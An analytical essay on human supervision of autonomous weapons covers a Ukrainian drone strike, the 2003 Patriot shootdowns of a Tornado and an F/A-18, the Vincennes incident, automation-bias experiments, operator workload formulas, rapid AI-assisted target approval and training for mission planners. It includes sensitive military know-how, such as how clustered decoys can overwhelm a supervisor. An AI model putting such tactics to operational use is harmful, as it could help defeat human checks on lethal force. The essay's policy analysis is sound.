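The physical evidence is better than for Bakhmut, but almost all of it comes from one side in the war. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but the newspaper's article did not include the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed that the photographed parts were its product. This identifies the computer the drones carried but does not show what it decided.

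Headlines called the drone "fully autonomous", and if the Ukrainian findings are right, nobody could have stopped it after launch. It is less clear who selected the target. If the target was the petrol station, a person selected it and the software only chose where to hit it, much as a guided missile might aim at a tank's engine. If each propane tank counts as a target, the software made the selection and the human was out of the loop. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That is true of the tanks, but the operators had also picked the site.

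The three people apparently died because the drone flew badly, not because its software misidentified them. The case is therefore poor evidence about machine recognition and more relevant to what is lost when nobody can intervene. A pilot watching the video might have flown over the building or turned away, though piloted drones also crash, and a jammer might have cut the link at that moment. Removing the link protected the drone from jamming but left nobody able to correct its course.

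### Has anyone fielded full autonomy?

Bondar and Mande wrote in a July 2026 paper that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning autonomy on board the drone. They later wrote in the same paper that "Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Taken literally, the two sentences are hard to reconcile.

These claims are consistent if they use different standards. Bondar and Mande call a drone end-to-end autonomous if it receives a goal, plans its own route, navigates without satellites, finds and identifies a target and decides how to strike it. V2U may not meet that standard, for instance because people load its route or terrain pictures before launch. The Pentagon's test is much narrower, and a drone can pass it while following a route that somebody else planned.

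By the narrower test, Russia has probably used out-of-the-loop weapons in combat since late 2025, and Ukraine may have done so once in 2024. If Ukraine did, CSIS was wrong to say in March 2025 that autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield, but only because of a trial that nobody had made public. Its statement still described normal practice correctly.

Full autonomy is still unusual. According to Meduza, until now armies had used machine vision at scale only to follow a target an operator had chosen. Ukrainian officials say Russia began testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia in May 2026. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says Ukraine is testing systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select their own targets. As of August, nobody had reported any deaths from these systems.

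The next weapons to choose their own targets may be cruise missiles. In August Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding a Jetson Orin computer in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, according to The Insider. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a November 2026 investigation by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, cites Ukrainian intelligence reports of cruise missiles that can search for and choose their targets. The computer alone doesn't show that the S-71M can do this, since it could be there for navigation. But a person who wanted to approve a cruise missile's target at the last moment would need a radio or satellite link that worked deep inside enemy territory.

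## Can a human supervisor intervene in time?

Even with a perfect data link, a supervisor can stop an attack only if they notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide to intervene, and get a stop command to the weapon before impact.

Suppose a munition marks a vehicle on its operator's screen and strikes it 12 seconds later unless the operator aborts the strike. The operator takes 3 seconds to notice the mark, 5 to see that the vehicle is an ambulance and 2 to decide, and the abort command takes 1 second to reach the munition. The command arrives 1 second before the strike would have happened. If the operator had spent the first 2 seconds looking at another screen, it would have arrived too late, even though the weapon had a human on the loop throughout.

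| Step | What the supervisor needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A sign of trouble, and attention to spare for it | The machine is confidently wrong and raises no alarm |
| Understand | Information other than the machine's own conclusion | The screen shows a missile symbol where there is a friendly aircraft |
| Decide | Time, authority and practice in doubting the machine | The crew has learned to fire quickly and trust the system |
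| Stop | A command that gets through and a weapon that can obey it | The link is down, or the missile cannot abort |

More time or a better link may not help a supervisor who has no reason to doubt the machine. Crews of Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence system, were in this position twice in 2003.

### The Tornado over Kuwait

Patriot fires guided missiles from the ground at aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it (Hawley, *Patriot Wars*, 2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s.

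Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming directly towards them. They had about a minute to decide. They sent an electronic query asking whether the object was friendly, received no answer, and fired. The Tornado's crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died instantly.

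The crew had several possible ways to learn that the Tornado was friendly, but none was working. The aircraft's transponder should have answered the query but had a fault, and the aircrew apparently had no warning of it. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of query that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had to radio headquarters through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of friendly flights.

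The computer's criteria were also too broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and an aircraft descending towards its base happened to fit them. The British board of inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing.

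The British report lists "autonomous" operation of the battery as a contributory factor, meaning that the battery was working without full contact with headquarters. The crew launched the missile themselves. US Central Command found that they had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Formally, the crew had the power to decide and a minute to do so, but almost everything they could see supported firing.

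### The F/A-18 near Karbala

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

Hawley writes that on 2 April radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director, the officer in charge of the engagement at battalion headquarters, told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The director wanted only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 on a bombing run near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

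Central Command's investigation concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Agreement among three stations is much weaker evidence that they have identified a target correctly if interference or shared data has misled them all than if each has checked the target independently.

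The standby rule was a sensible attempt to put a person back in control. It failed because the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight, which Patriot allows, and said there had been enough evidence to do so. Hawley thought this was hindsight. To abort in time, the director would first have had to realise that an order meant as preparation had launched a missile, and then that the track was false.

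### Why the crews trusted the machine

In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed all three incidents and blamed the poor performance of the electronic identification system, weak links between air-defence units, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks but not this war. In 30 days, Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

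Those numbers help explain why the crews' trust was both understandable and dangerous. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts only 11 engagements by American Patriot units, so 2 in 11, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. Many sorties never came near a battery, so the first figure understates the risk to those that did. Still, because real targets are so rare, a system that classifies almost every aircraft correctly can be wrong about a large share of those it engages.

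The record is worse for anti-radiation missile alarms, the kind that led to the deaths of the Tornado's crew. All nine correct engagements were against ballistic missiles. The only time an American crew fired at a supposed anti-radiation missile, the target was the Tornado. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the coalition controlled the skies, so almost any aircraft had to be friendly, and that if Patriot could not tell planes from missiles, it needed much stricter rules for firing.

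Hawley reports that a series of tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but developers did not fully correct the problem and crews never learned about it in training. Instead, units learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied". Units also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army later changed its training.

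Hawley calls the result automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Boredom made this bias worse. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

The Army still had reason to keep the automation on. Patriot engaged all nine threatening missiles, with eight successes and one probable success. A crew that rejected every alarm would have spared two aircraft but let those nine missiles through. Hawley says that intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for people to control directly. He traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for fighting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot operated lower down, among thousands of friendly aircraft.

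### When people misread a machine that was right

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistakenly shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had the Aegis combat system, but its captain, Will Rogers, made the decision to fire.

Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner climbing along a commercial route and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members nevertheless told Rogers that it was descending towards the ship, and one reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably distorted how the crew read the data. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, had watched the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat.

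Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, more than three times as long as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. The extra time did not help, because the reports reaching him were wrong. Rogers's crew might have saved the airliner by trusting their system more, whereas the Patriot crews needed to trust theirs less, so it would be a mistake simply to advise operators to be more sceptical. They need to know where their particular system tends to fail and have a way to check it when it does.

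The ship's displays contributed to the *Vincennes* error. The large screens did not show altitude, so an operator had to compare successive readings on a small screen to see whether an aircraft was climbing. Fogarty recommended changing this.

In *Trust in the Machine*, a US Naval War College paper, Montgomery (2019) draws a broader lesson in favour of automation. Montgomery argues that policymakers assume people have enough time and better judgment than machines, even though tense patrols between peace and war make human error more likely. The paper's opening scene, in which a ship waits for its operators' permission and sinks, is fictional. The *Vincennes* case supports Montgomery's doubts about human judgment better than it supports letting Aegis fire unaided, since nobody knows what the system would have done with its own correct data under that day's firing rules.

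Identification errors have also continued. In December 2024 an American warship shot down a US Navy Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both crew members ejected safely.

### Experiments on automation bias

Laboratory experiments can measure how often people miss a machine's errors, while accidents show only how a check failed. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task. All the students had gauges that were always correct, and half also had an automated aid that alerted them to events and recommended actions. The researchers told this half that the aid could be wrong.

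When the aid failed to report an event, students who had the aid missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it 65% of the time, even though their gauges contradicted it. Missing unreported events matters most with a human on the loop, because an operator who relies on alarms may stop looking for trouble between them. Following wrong recommendations matters more when a person has to approve each target.

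Students in a laboratory had little at stake and only brief practice. But an earlier study by Mosier and colleagues, *Automation Bias* (1998), tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator. Despite their experience, the pilots missed about 55% of the events that the automation failed to report.

A more military experiment suggests that the form of the advice matters. Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, asked 18 people to match friendly artillery units to enemy targets under time pressure. The automation was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Correct advice made people faster and more accurate. When the advice was wrong, they did worse with software that recommended a choice than with software that only organised the information, and the difference was larger when the software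 was right 80% of the time. More reliable software can therefore leave its operators less able to catch the errors it still makes.

A supervisor's knowledge of AI also affects automation bias, but more knowledge does not steadily reduce it. In the largest study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants then saw a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most.

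This implies that a brief introduction to AI might turn distrust into overconfidence, although Horowitz and Kahn compared different people and did not train anyone. Their participants were members of the public, not soldiers, and their errors put no lives at risk. Military AI tools have also changed greatly since the study. Testing trained officers on current targeting software, with known errors hidden among its recommendations, would be more informative.

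### How many weapons can one person watch?

So far the supervisor has had one decision to make at a time. A person watching several weapons can be good at catching errors and still be too late, because the trouble started while they were dealing with something else. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple way to estimate the limit in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003):

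N = neglect time / interaction time + 1

N is the number of vehicles one person can handle. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can safely go without attention, and interaction time is how long it then needs attention. If each drone has a neglect time of 120 seconds and an interaction time of 20 seconds, the operator can attend to six others before returning to the first, so N = 120 / 20 + 1 = 7.

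The estimate assumes that the operator moves instantly from one drone to the next. In practice, the operator needs time to remember what a drone was doing, and a drone may have to wait while the operator finishes with another. If this adds 20 seconds per drone, each drone takes up 40 seconds, and the operator can handle only 120 / 40 + 1 = 4 drones.

Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell simulated one operator supervising several drones in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervision of Multiple UAVs* (2008). Counting the time drones spent waiting for the operator lowered their estimates of how many drones a person could handle by up to 67%. The main cause was that operators lost track of the situation and did not realise that a drone needed them. Even when the drones acted by themselves unless the operator objected, capacity was 36% lower than predicted by the formula that excludes waiting time.

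In another experiment, reported in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) had people redirect simulated Tomahawk missiles in flight to new targets. The operators performed about as well with 12 missiles as with 8, but significantly worse with 16. Twelve is surprisingly high, but these missiles flew themselves and did not choose targets, so the operators weren't watching for a mistaken attack.

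Even four weapons may be too many for one operator to supervise if they choose their own targets. The formula uses averages and works best when weapons need attention one after another. Suppose four munitions each give 20 seconds' warning before a strike, and checking a target takes 15 seconds. The operator can check all four if the warnings are spread out. If they arrive together, the operator checks one target, has 5 seconds left for the second, and never looks at the other two. An enemy can cause this deliberately by placing several decoys close together, and a commander can cause it by timing every munition to strike at once.

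A force can truthfully report that its operators check nearly all strikes on an ordinary day, even though they check very few during a large attack, when mistakes may be most likely.

### Approving targets from a list

Many of the same problems arise when software proposes targets and a person approves them before any weapon is launched. At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

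The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses. They included staff of Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International, and the ethicist Joe Chapa, who had published the essay *Please Stop Saying "Human-In-The-Loop"* in 2024. None represented the Pentagon, so the hearing mostly set out the critics' case.

The United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, its 2026 campaign against Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. According to Just Security, this was ten times as many as it could process before it had Maven, a system that uses AI to help find and manage targets. The review of each target may have taken longer than 86 seconds, since many people could have worked in parallel and analysts may have studied some of the sites for years. Outsiders can't tell how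 thorough the checks were without knowing how many people reviewed the targets and what they did.

The commission's record also includes a 2024 report in +972 Magazine by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, which does describe individual approvals. Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a militant, mainly to check that the target was a man. They said the army knew the program was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military disputed this account and said that analysts had to verify each target independently. If the officers were right, a person approved each target but sometimes hardly examined the evidence.

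One officer who spends 20 seconds on each target can approve 1,000 targets in about five and a half hours. At 10 minutes each, the same list takes 167 hours, or a full eight-hour shift for 21 officers. If 10% of the entries are wrong, the list contains 100 errors, and a commander has to decide whether finding some of them is worth assigning 20 more officers. Unlike a ship's crew facing an incoming missile, a headquarters planning strikes on fixed buildings can often choose its own pace, so if it approves targets too quickly to check them, it may be doing so by choice.

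More time would not necessarily have prevented the strike on an elementary school in Minab during the Iran campaign, which killed at least 175 people, mostly children, according to Common Dreams. Members of Congress asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a human had verified it. Just Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error, and that recent reporting indicates commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. If so, somebody had noticed the problem, but commanders went ahead anyway. A supervisor needs enough authority to be heeded, as well as the time and knowledge to object.

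### Can supervision be made to work?

One reply is that these failures come from bad equipment and excessive workloads, which armed forces can fix. Cowen and Williams list remedies including displays that show what the automation is doing and the steps behind its decision, and tasks and simulated emergencies that keep operators alert. They also prefer systems that wait for consent, because a person who only watches for exceptions drifts into agreement more easily.

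Better displays would probably have helped in both wars. A large warning that the batteries were in automatic mode might have prevented the tactical director's order, and an arrow showing that Flight 655 was climbing might have saved it. Rovira and colleagues' results also support displays that set out the evidence without recommending a choice. Alerts are less certain to help. They are useful to an operator who is looking elsewhere, but software can't warn of a mistake it doesn't detect, and Skitka's students did badly partly because they waited for the aid to prompt them.

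Requiring approval is not enough either, since the crew that killed Main and Williams chose to fire. They needed evidence independent of Patriot's classification, such as information from headquarters about friendly flights. The Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, reflects similar thinking. For five years, it would require commanders to check AI-generated targets against a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This would catch many software errors, but not an error that both sources had copied from the same old map.

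Giving each supervisor fewer weapons or targets is the most dependable remedy because it leaves more time for every step, but it requires more people. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for the speed and scale of military AI to stay within its users' "cognitive capacities". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), addressed to the armed services committees in Congress, calls for anyone who approves lethal force to have enough time and information for genuine judgment.

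An armed force could quantify these demands by planting known errors in realistic exercises. Suppose operators stop 90 of 100 wrong attacks when they each watch two munitions, but only 40 when they each watch eight. The force could then limit each operator to two, or acknowledge that it expects operators watching eight to miss most wrong attacks. It would also have to count how many correct attacks the operators stopped, because an operator who vetoed every attack would stop all 100 wrong ones.

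Such tests would expose weak supervision, but they can't give a crew more time. Against the fastest missiles, a ship's crew has to rely on the firing rules it set beforehand. In the Tornado case, too, the choices people made in advance mattered more than anything the firing crew did in its one minute. If somebody had narrowed the computer's criteria to missiles that Iraq might fire, the crew might never have seen the symbol.

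## What training do mission planners and supervisors need?

The harder it is to intervene during a mission, the more of the judgments people have to make before launch. An operator who approves each target can look at the vehicle seconds before the strike. If a munition searches for 30 minutes without a communications link, people may have made their last decision half an hour before the warhead explodes, and that decision had to account for every vehicle the munition might encounter.

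Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, argues in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that a decision made that early can be enough. In his view, people have exercised appropriate judgment if the strike follows from their deliberate decision to carry out a lawful attack, even if the weapon then picks the target. Supervising every step would often be impractical. One American air-dropped munition releases 40 small warheads that each find and attack an armoured vehicle within seconds, so supervising each warhead would take 40 operators.

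This standard alone would be too easy to meet, since an officer who knew almost nothing about the weapon could still sign the order deliberately. Work therefore adds that whoever authorises the attack must know enough about the weapon's expected performance, the target, the surroundings and any civilians there to judge whether the attack is lawful. So whether a launch decision involves real judgment depends largely on what that person has learned.

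### What a planner decides before launch

A planner has at least seven things to settle, and each requires particular knowledge.

| Decision | Example | What the planner has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | One model of rocket launcher, but not its supply lorries | What the software mistakes for that launcher |
| Area | The valley floor, excluding the village | How accurately the weapon knows its own position |
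| Duration | 14:00 to 14:30 | How fast targets and civilians move |
| Expected civilian presence | Two lorries on the road in that half-hour | Where the estimate came from and when it expires |
| Abort conditions | Stop if smoke hides the ground | Which problems the weapon can detect by itself |
| Lost-link behaviour | Wait two minutes, then land in a marsh | Where jamming is likely and who lives below |
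| Authority to change the plan | A supervisor may cancel, but only the commander may extend | Who can still reach the weapon, and how quickly |

Area and duration are hard to set because they affect each other. The US Navy's Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the early 1980s flew to a ship's estimated position and, if it found nothing, searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. That area grows with the square of that time. A launcher that can drive at 40 km/h in any direction could be anywhere within about 140 km² after ten minutes and 560 km² after twenty. With one similar-looking vehicle per 20 km², a munition searching for the launcher might encounter 7 such vehicles in the smaller area and 28 in the larger one. Roads would limit where the launcher could go, but the other vehicles use the same roads.

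LOCAAS was a small munition designed to find hidden missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles and search 62 square miles (160 km²). Work writes that it tested successfully, but the Pentagon abandoned it before it entered service because leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially in larger or longer searches. A data link would have let someone check its targets, but it would have added cost and given the enemy something to attack.

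Planners can reduce some of a supervisor's work in advance by choosing the right place to use a weapon. CAPTOR, an American mine from 1979, was moored in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. It did not attack surface ships, there were no civilians at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the mines were. Planners can rarely find an area that empty on land.

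An estimate of how many civilians are present goes out of date, so it needs an expiry time. It makes sense to let more people narrow a plan than widen it. A supervisor who sees a bus must be able to cancel the attack within seconds without asking anyone. Widening the plan, for example by adding two kilometres to the search area, brings in people and vehicles that nobody has considered.

### What planners need to know about the weapon

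Planners need to see a list of what the software confuses with what, and to practise comparing it with the traffic in a real place. A single accuracy score is of very little use to them. Suppose software is tested on 1,000 vehicles, including 100 timber lorries, and labels 950 correctly. If 40 of its 50 errors come from calling timber lorries rocket launchers, it is 95% accurate overall but mislabels 40% of timber lorries. A planner could ignore this in a desert, but should not let the weapon choose targets in a logging valley.

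They also need to know which conditions the testers tried. If the weapon passed separate tests in snow and at dusk, but nobody tested it in both at once, its error rate in snow at dusk is unknown, and averaging the two results would be a guess. The commander may still accept the risk, but the planner has to report that the error rate is unknown.

A software update can make this knowledge out of date. An update might raise the share of launchers the software finds from 80% to 90% while tripling the share of lorries it mistakes for launchers. Its developers could reasonably call that an improvement, but the planner in the logging valley might have to cancel. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires testing after changes, to confirm that critical safety features still work and to find any new "operating states". It also requires a new senior review if the algorithms, targets, surroundings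 or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. But it requires only "periodic" reviews of training, and yearly course revisions will not keep up with weekly software changes. Planners would need a short briefing with each version, explaining what changed and which tests the engineers repeated.

The hardest skill is recognising when a plan no longer suits the situation. Planners can make this easier by writing down the facts a plan depends on, such as "the launchers are still in the quarry", and naming someone to check each one just before launch. Instructors could teach the skill by giving students a sound plan, changing one fact and asking whether the plan would still work. In some exercises the change should make no difference, so that students don't learn to cancel every time.

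### What supervisors need to practise

Supervisors rarely see the errors they are there to catch. If one recommendation in 500 is wrong and a supervisor handles 20 a day, a wrong one appears about every 25 days, and the supervisor may approve it without ever learning it was wrong. A simulator can present ten errors in an afternoon, but trainees soon expect them and become more alert than they would be on a quiet night. A good course would need both short sessions full of errors, to teach what they look like, and long sessions with one error or none.

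Supervisors also need to practice handling lost links, because they have to keep track of weapons they can't see. An instructor could cut the link without warning and ask the trainee where each munition is, what it will do next and whether it will still accept commands when contact returns. In 2003, a Patriot officer gave an order to get ready, and the system launched a missile. That officer needed a similar habit of asking what the system would do by itself once the order went out.

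Refusing a machine's recommendation is partly a social skill. Trainees who know that the instructor is timing them will learn to agree quickly, as Patriot crews did. Commanders need to take part in the exercises to get used to subordinates refusing. Besides learning to doubt the machine, supervisors have to be good at recognising targets themselves. In an analysis of American operations in Afghanistan that Work cites, misidentified targets caused about half of the civilian casualties, and people made most of those mistakes.

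The demands on each person change with the level of control.

| Level | Planner | Supervisor or operator | Commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Chooses an area and time in which the link should last until approval | Judges every target and refuses bad recommendations | Provides enough operators and enough time |
| On the loop | Spaces out the attacks so that one person can check them | Notices trouble without a prompt, knows the current mode and stops the weapon in time | Limits how many weapons each person watches |
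| Out of the loop | Has to foresee the civilians, similar-looking vehicles and changes the weapon may meet | Checks the plan's assumptions until launch, then can do nothing | Answers for a general approval of attacks nobody has yet seen |

Removing the supervisor shifts most of the need for training to the planner and the commander, who have to imagine what a supervisor would have seen.

### A mission in a logging valley

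In this fictional mission with invented figures, a brigade wants to destroy three rocket launchers that a reconnaissance drone detected in a quarry at noon. The planner expects heavy jamming and chooses munitions that will search the quarry from 14:00 to 14:30 and attack without further approval. In clear air, the software finds 80% of launchers and mistakes 2% of timber lorries for launchers. The planner expects two lorries to pass, so the munitions should mark an average of 2.4 launchers and 0.04 lorries as targets. The commander approves the plan.

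At 13:40 the drone finds the launchers parked beside a sawmill three kilometres to the north, on a road that carries ten lorries every half-hour. Smoke from a burning field has also spread across the valley. In tests in smoke, the software mistook 15% of lorries for launchers. The table is based on the assumption that it still finds 80% of the launchers.

| Plan | Launchers present | Lorries expected | Launchers marked | Lorries marked |
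|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarry, as planned at noon | 3 | 2 | 2.4 | 0.04 |
| Quarry, as things stand at 13:40 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Sawmill, 30 minutes | 3 | 10 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Sawmill, 15 minutes | 3 | 5 | 2.4 | 0.75 |

Although nobody has changed the approved plan, it can no longer achieve anything because the launchers are gone from the quarry. Anything the munitions attack there will be the wrong target.

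Moving the search to the sawmill brings the launchers back within reach, but 38% of the marked vehicles would be lorries. Halving the time cuts this to 24%, because the parked launchers are still there and fewer lorries pass. The planner decides that this is still too high for munitions that attack unsupervised, and proposes that an operator approve each target, although jamming could then stop the attack. If the operator rejects nine out of ten marked lorries, the expected number of wrong strikes falls to 0.075 per mission, or about one in every 13 missions.

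These changes move the search area, so the planner can't make them alone, and the commander and a lawyer review the plan again. They approve it with a new instruction for munitions that lose their link. A munition less than ten seconds from an approved target will continue, and any other will wait two minutes and then land in a marsh.

At 14:06 the software identifies a pile of logs under a tarpaulin as a launcher, but the operator sees the error and refuses the attack. The operator then approves attacks on two real launchers, and the munitions destroy both. At 14:11 jamming cuts the link, and the last munition comes down in the marsh.

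The third launcher is still beside the sawmill, so the commander wants to launch another munition and search for 30 more minutes. The planner points out that the estimate of ten lorries every half-hour holds only until 14:30, when the shift ends and the workers drive home along that road. The commander cancels. That evening the third launcher fires on the brigade, and it may kill someone. Exercises should include outcomes like this, because students who only see restraint rewarded will not learn that it can endanger their own forces.

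### What the Pentagon already requires

Directive 3000.09 divides responsibility for training among several offices. The armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgment and follow the law of war. They must also review training, tactics and doctrine so that operators and commanders understand what a weapon's autonomy can and can't do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. A senior Pentagon official sets policy on training individuals, units and staffs, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs develops joint doctrine. Before a weapon that needs senior review enters service, three top officials must verify that adequate training exists and that operators and commanders use it.

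These duties cover the right subjects, but the Department of Defense sets no minimum hours or pass mark in the directive. It also requires certification for operators but does not name mission planners in that requirement. The directive defines an operator as someone "who operates a platform or weapon system", which leaves unclear whether a planner who programs an out-of-the-loop munition counts. Naming planners explicitly would be safer, because they may have more influence than anyone else over whom such a munition kills.

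The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review, including its check on training, "in cases of urgent military need". The services would still have to certify their operators, but training has suffered in urgent situations before. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) describes how the military rushed prototype unmanned systems into combat in Iraq and Afghanistan before it had worked out how to use them. Training was immature, and troops often could not use the systems properly.

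The Defense Science Board recommended including unmanned systems in war games and pre-deployment training, and giving operators in every service a common way to report how the systems behaved. It also suggested starting before the autonomous version was ready, with a person controlling a stand-in machine, so that crews could work out how they wanted to use the machine while engineers could still change it. Starting early matters more for autonomous weapons than for older equipment because, as the board noted, correcting poor performance may require new software instead of new tactics.

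The board also recommended training that would "explicitly build trust in autonomous systems", because it had found that operators' distrust was holding the technology back. That recommendation looks less wise given the experience of the Patriot crews of 2003, who trusted their system too much. Training should aim for trust that matches the weapon's record in the conditions at hand, which could mean trusting Patriot against ballistic missiles but doubting its alarms about anti-radiation missiles.

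After the Patriot shootdowns, Hawley and colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory urged the Army to rethink which tasks it automated and what it expected operators to do, and to have crews develop expertise instead of rehearsing fixed drills. The Army changed its training, but a better course helps little if its graduates soon move to other jobs.

### New careers in robotics

The American services have begun to create jobs in which people can build this expertise. The Navy set up a robotics warfare rating (an enlisted specialty) in February 2024 and described the initial pool of sailors as "small and selective" (Correll, 2024, *Navy introduces new robotics warfare rating*).

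In October 2026 ten warrant officers became the first graduates of an Army Special Forces course for "robotics technician integrators". Over 19 weeks they wrote code, built AI skills and used ground robots, drones, sensors and electronic-warfare equipment (Lawrence, 2026, *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics Technician Integrators*). The course's architect, Chief Warrant Officer Michael Updike, had seen a gap, from brigade level upwards, in understanding how to use robots in operations. The graduates will advise commanders at that level, and the Army's acting chief of staff wants to expand the scheme across the service.

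An adviser like this could help a planner ask what the software confuses or what the last update changed. But the course has a wider purpose than supervising weapons, and Lawrence does not report whether its graduates plan better or catch more errors. If they do, selection might explain part of the difference, because candidates had to pass interviews, a psychological assessment and a test of basic coding, software and robotics knowledge.

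The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 and said that each military department would phase in new occupational specialties for autonomy (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). In a memo the next day, the Army ordered the creation of its own Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (Scanlon, 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*).

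A Pentagon memo of 30 November gave the planners of the Autonomous Warfare Command until 4 December to direct the services on career fields and ratings for robotics. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) also reports deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for an initial working capability. The command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

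Career fields would let people stay in the work long enough to become experts, but creating one doesn't determine what its members learn. The command's approved mission is to build cheap unmanned forces quickly and in large numbers, and Hegseth wants operators and engineers to adapt them in fast cycles. Fast cycles could help training if operators' reports reach the engineers within days. They could also worsen the problem of software updates, since each change may invalidate something planners have learned.

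### From "control" to "command"

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues for changing what the military asks of the people in charge. It defines meaningful human control as an operator directly overseeing a system and being able to intervene. It argues that this suits war badly, partly because relying on an operator creates delays and vulnerable communications links, and partly because armed forces already assign responsibility through the chain of command.

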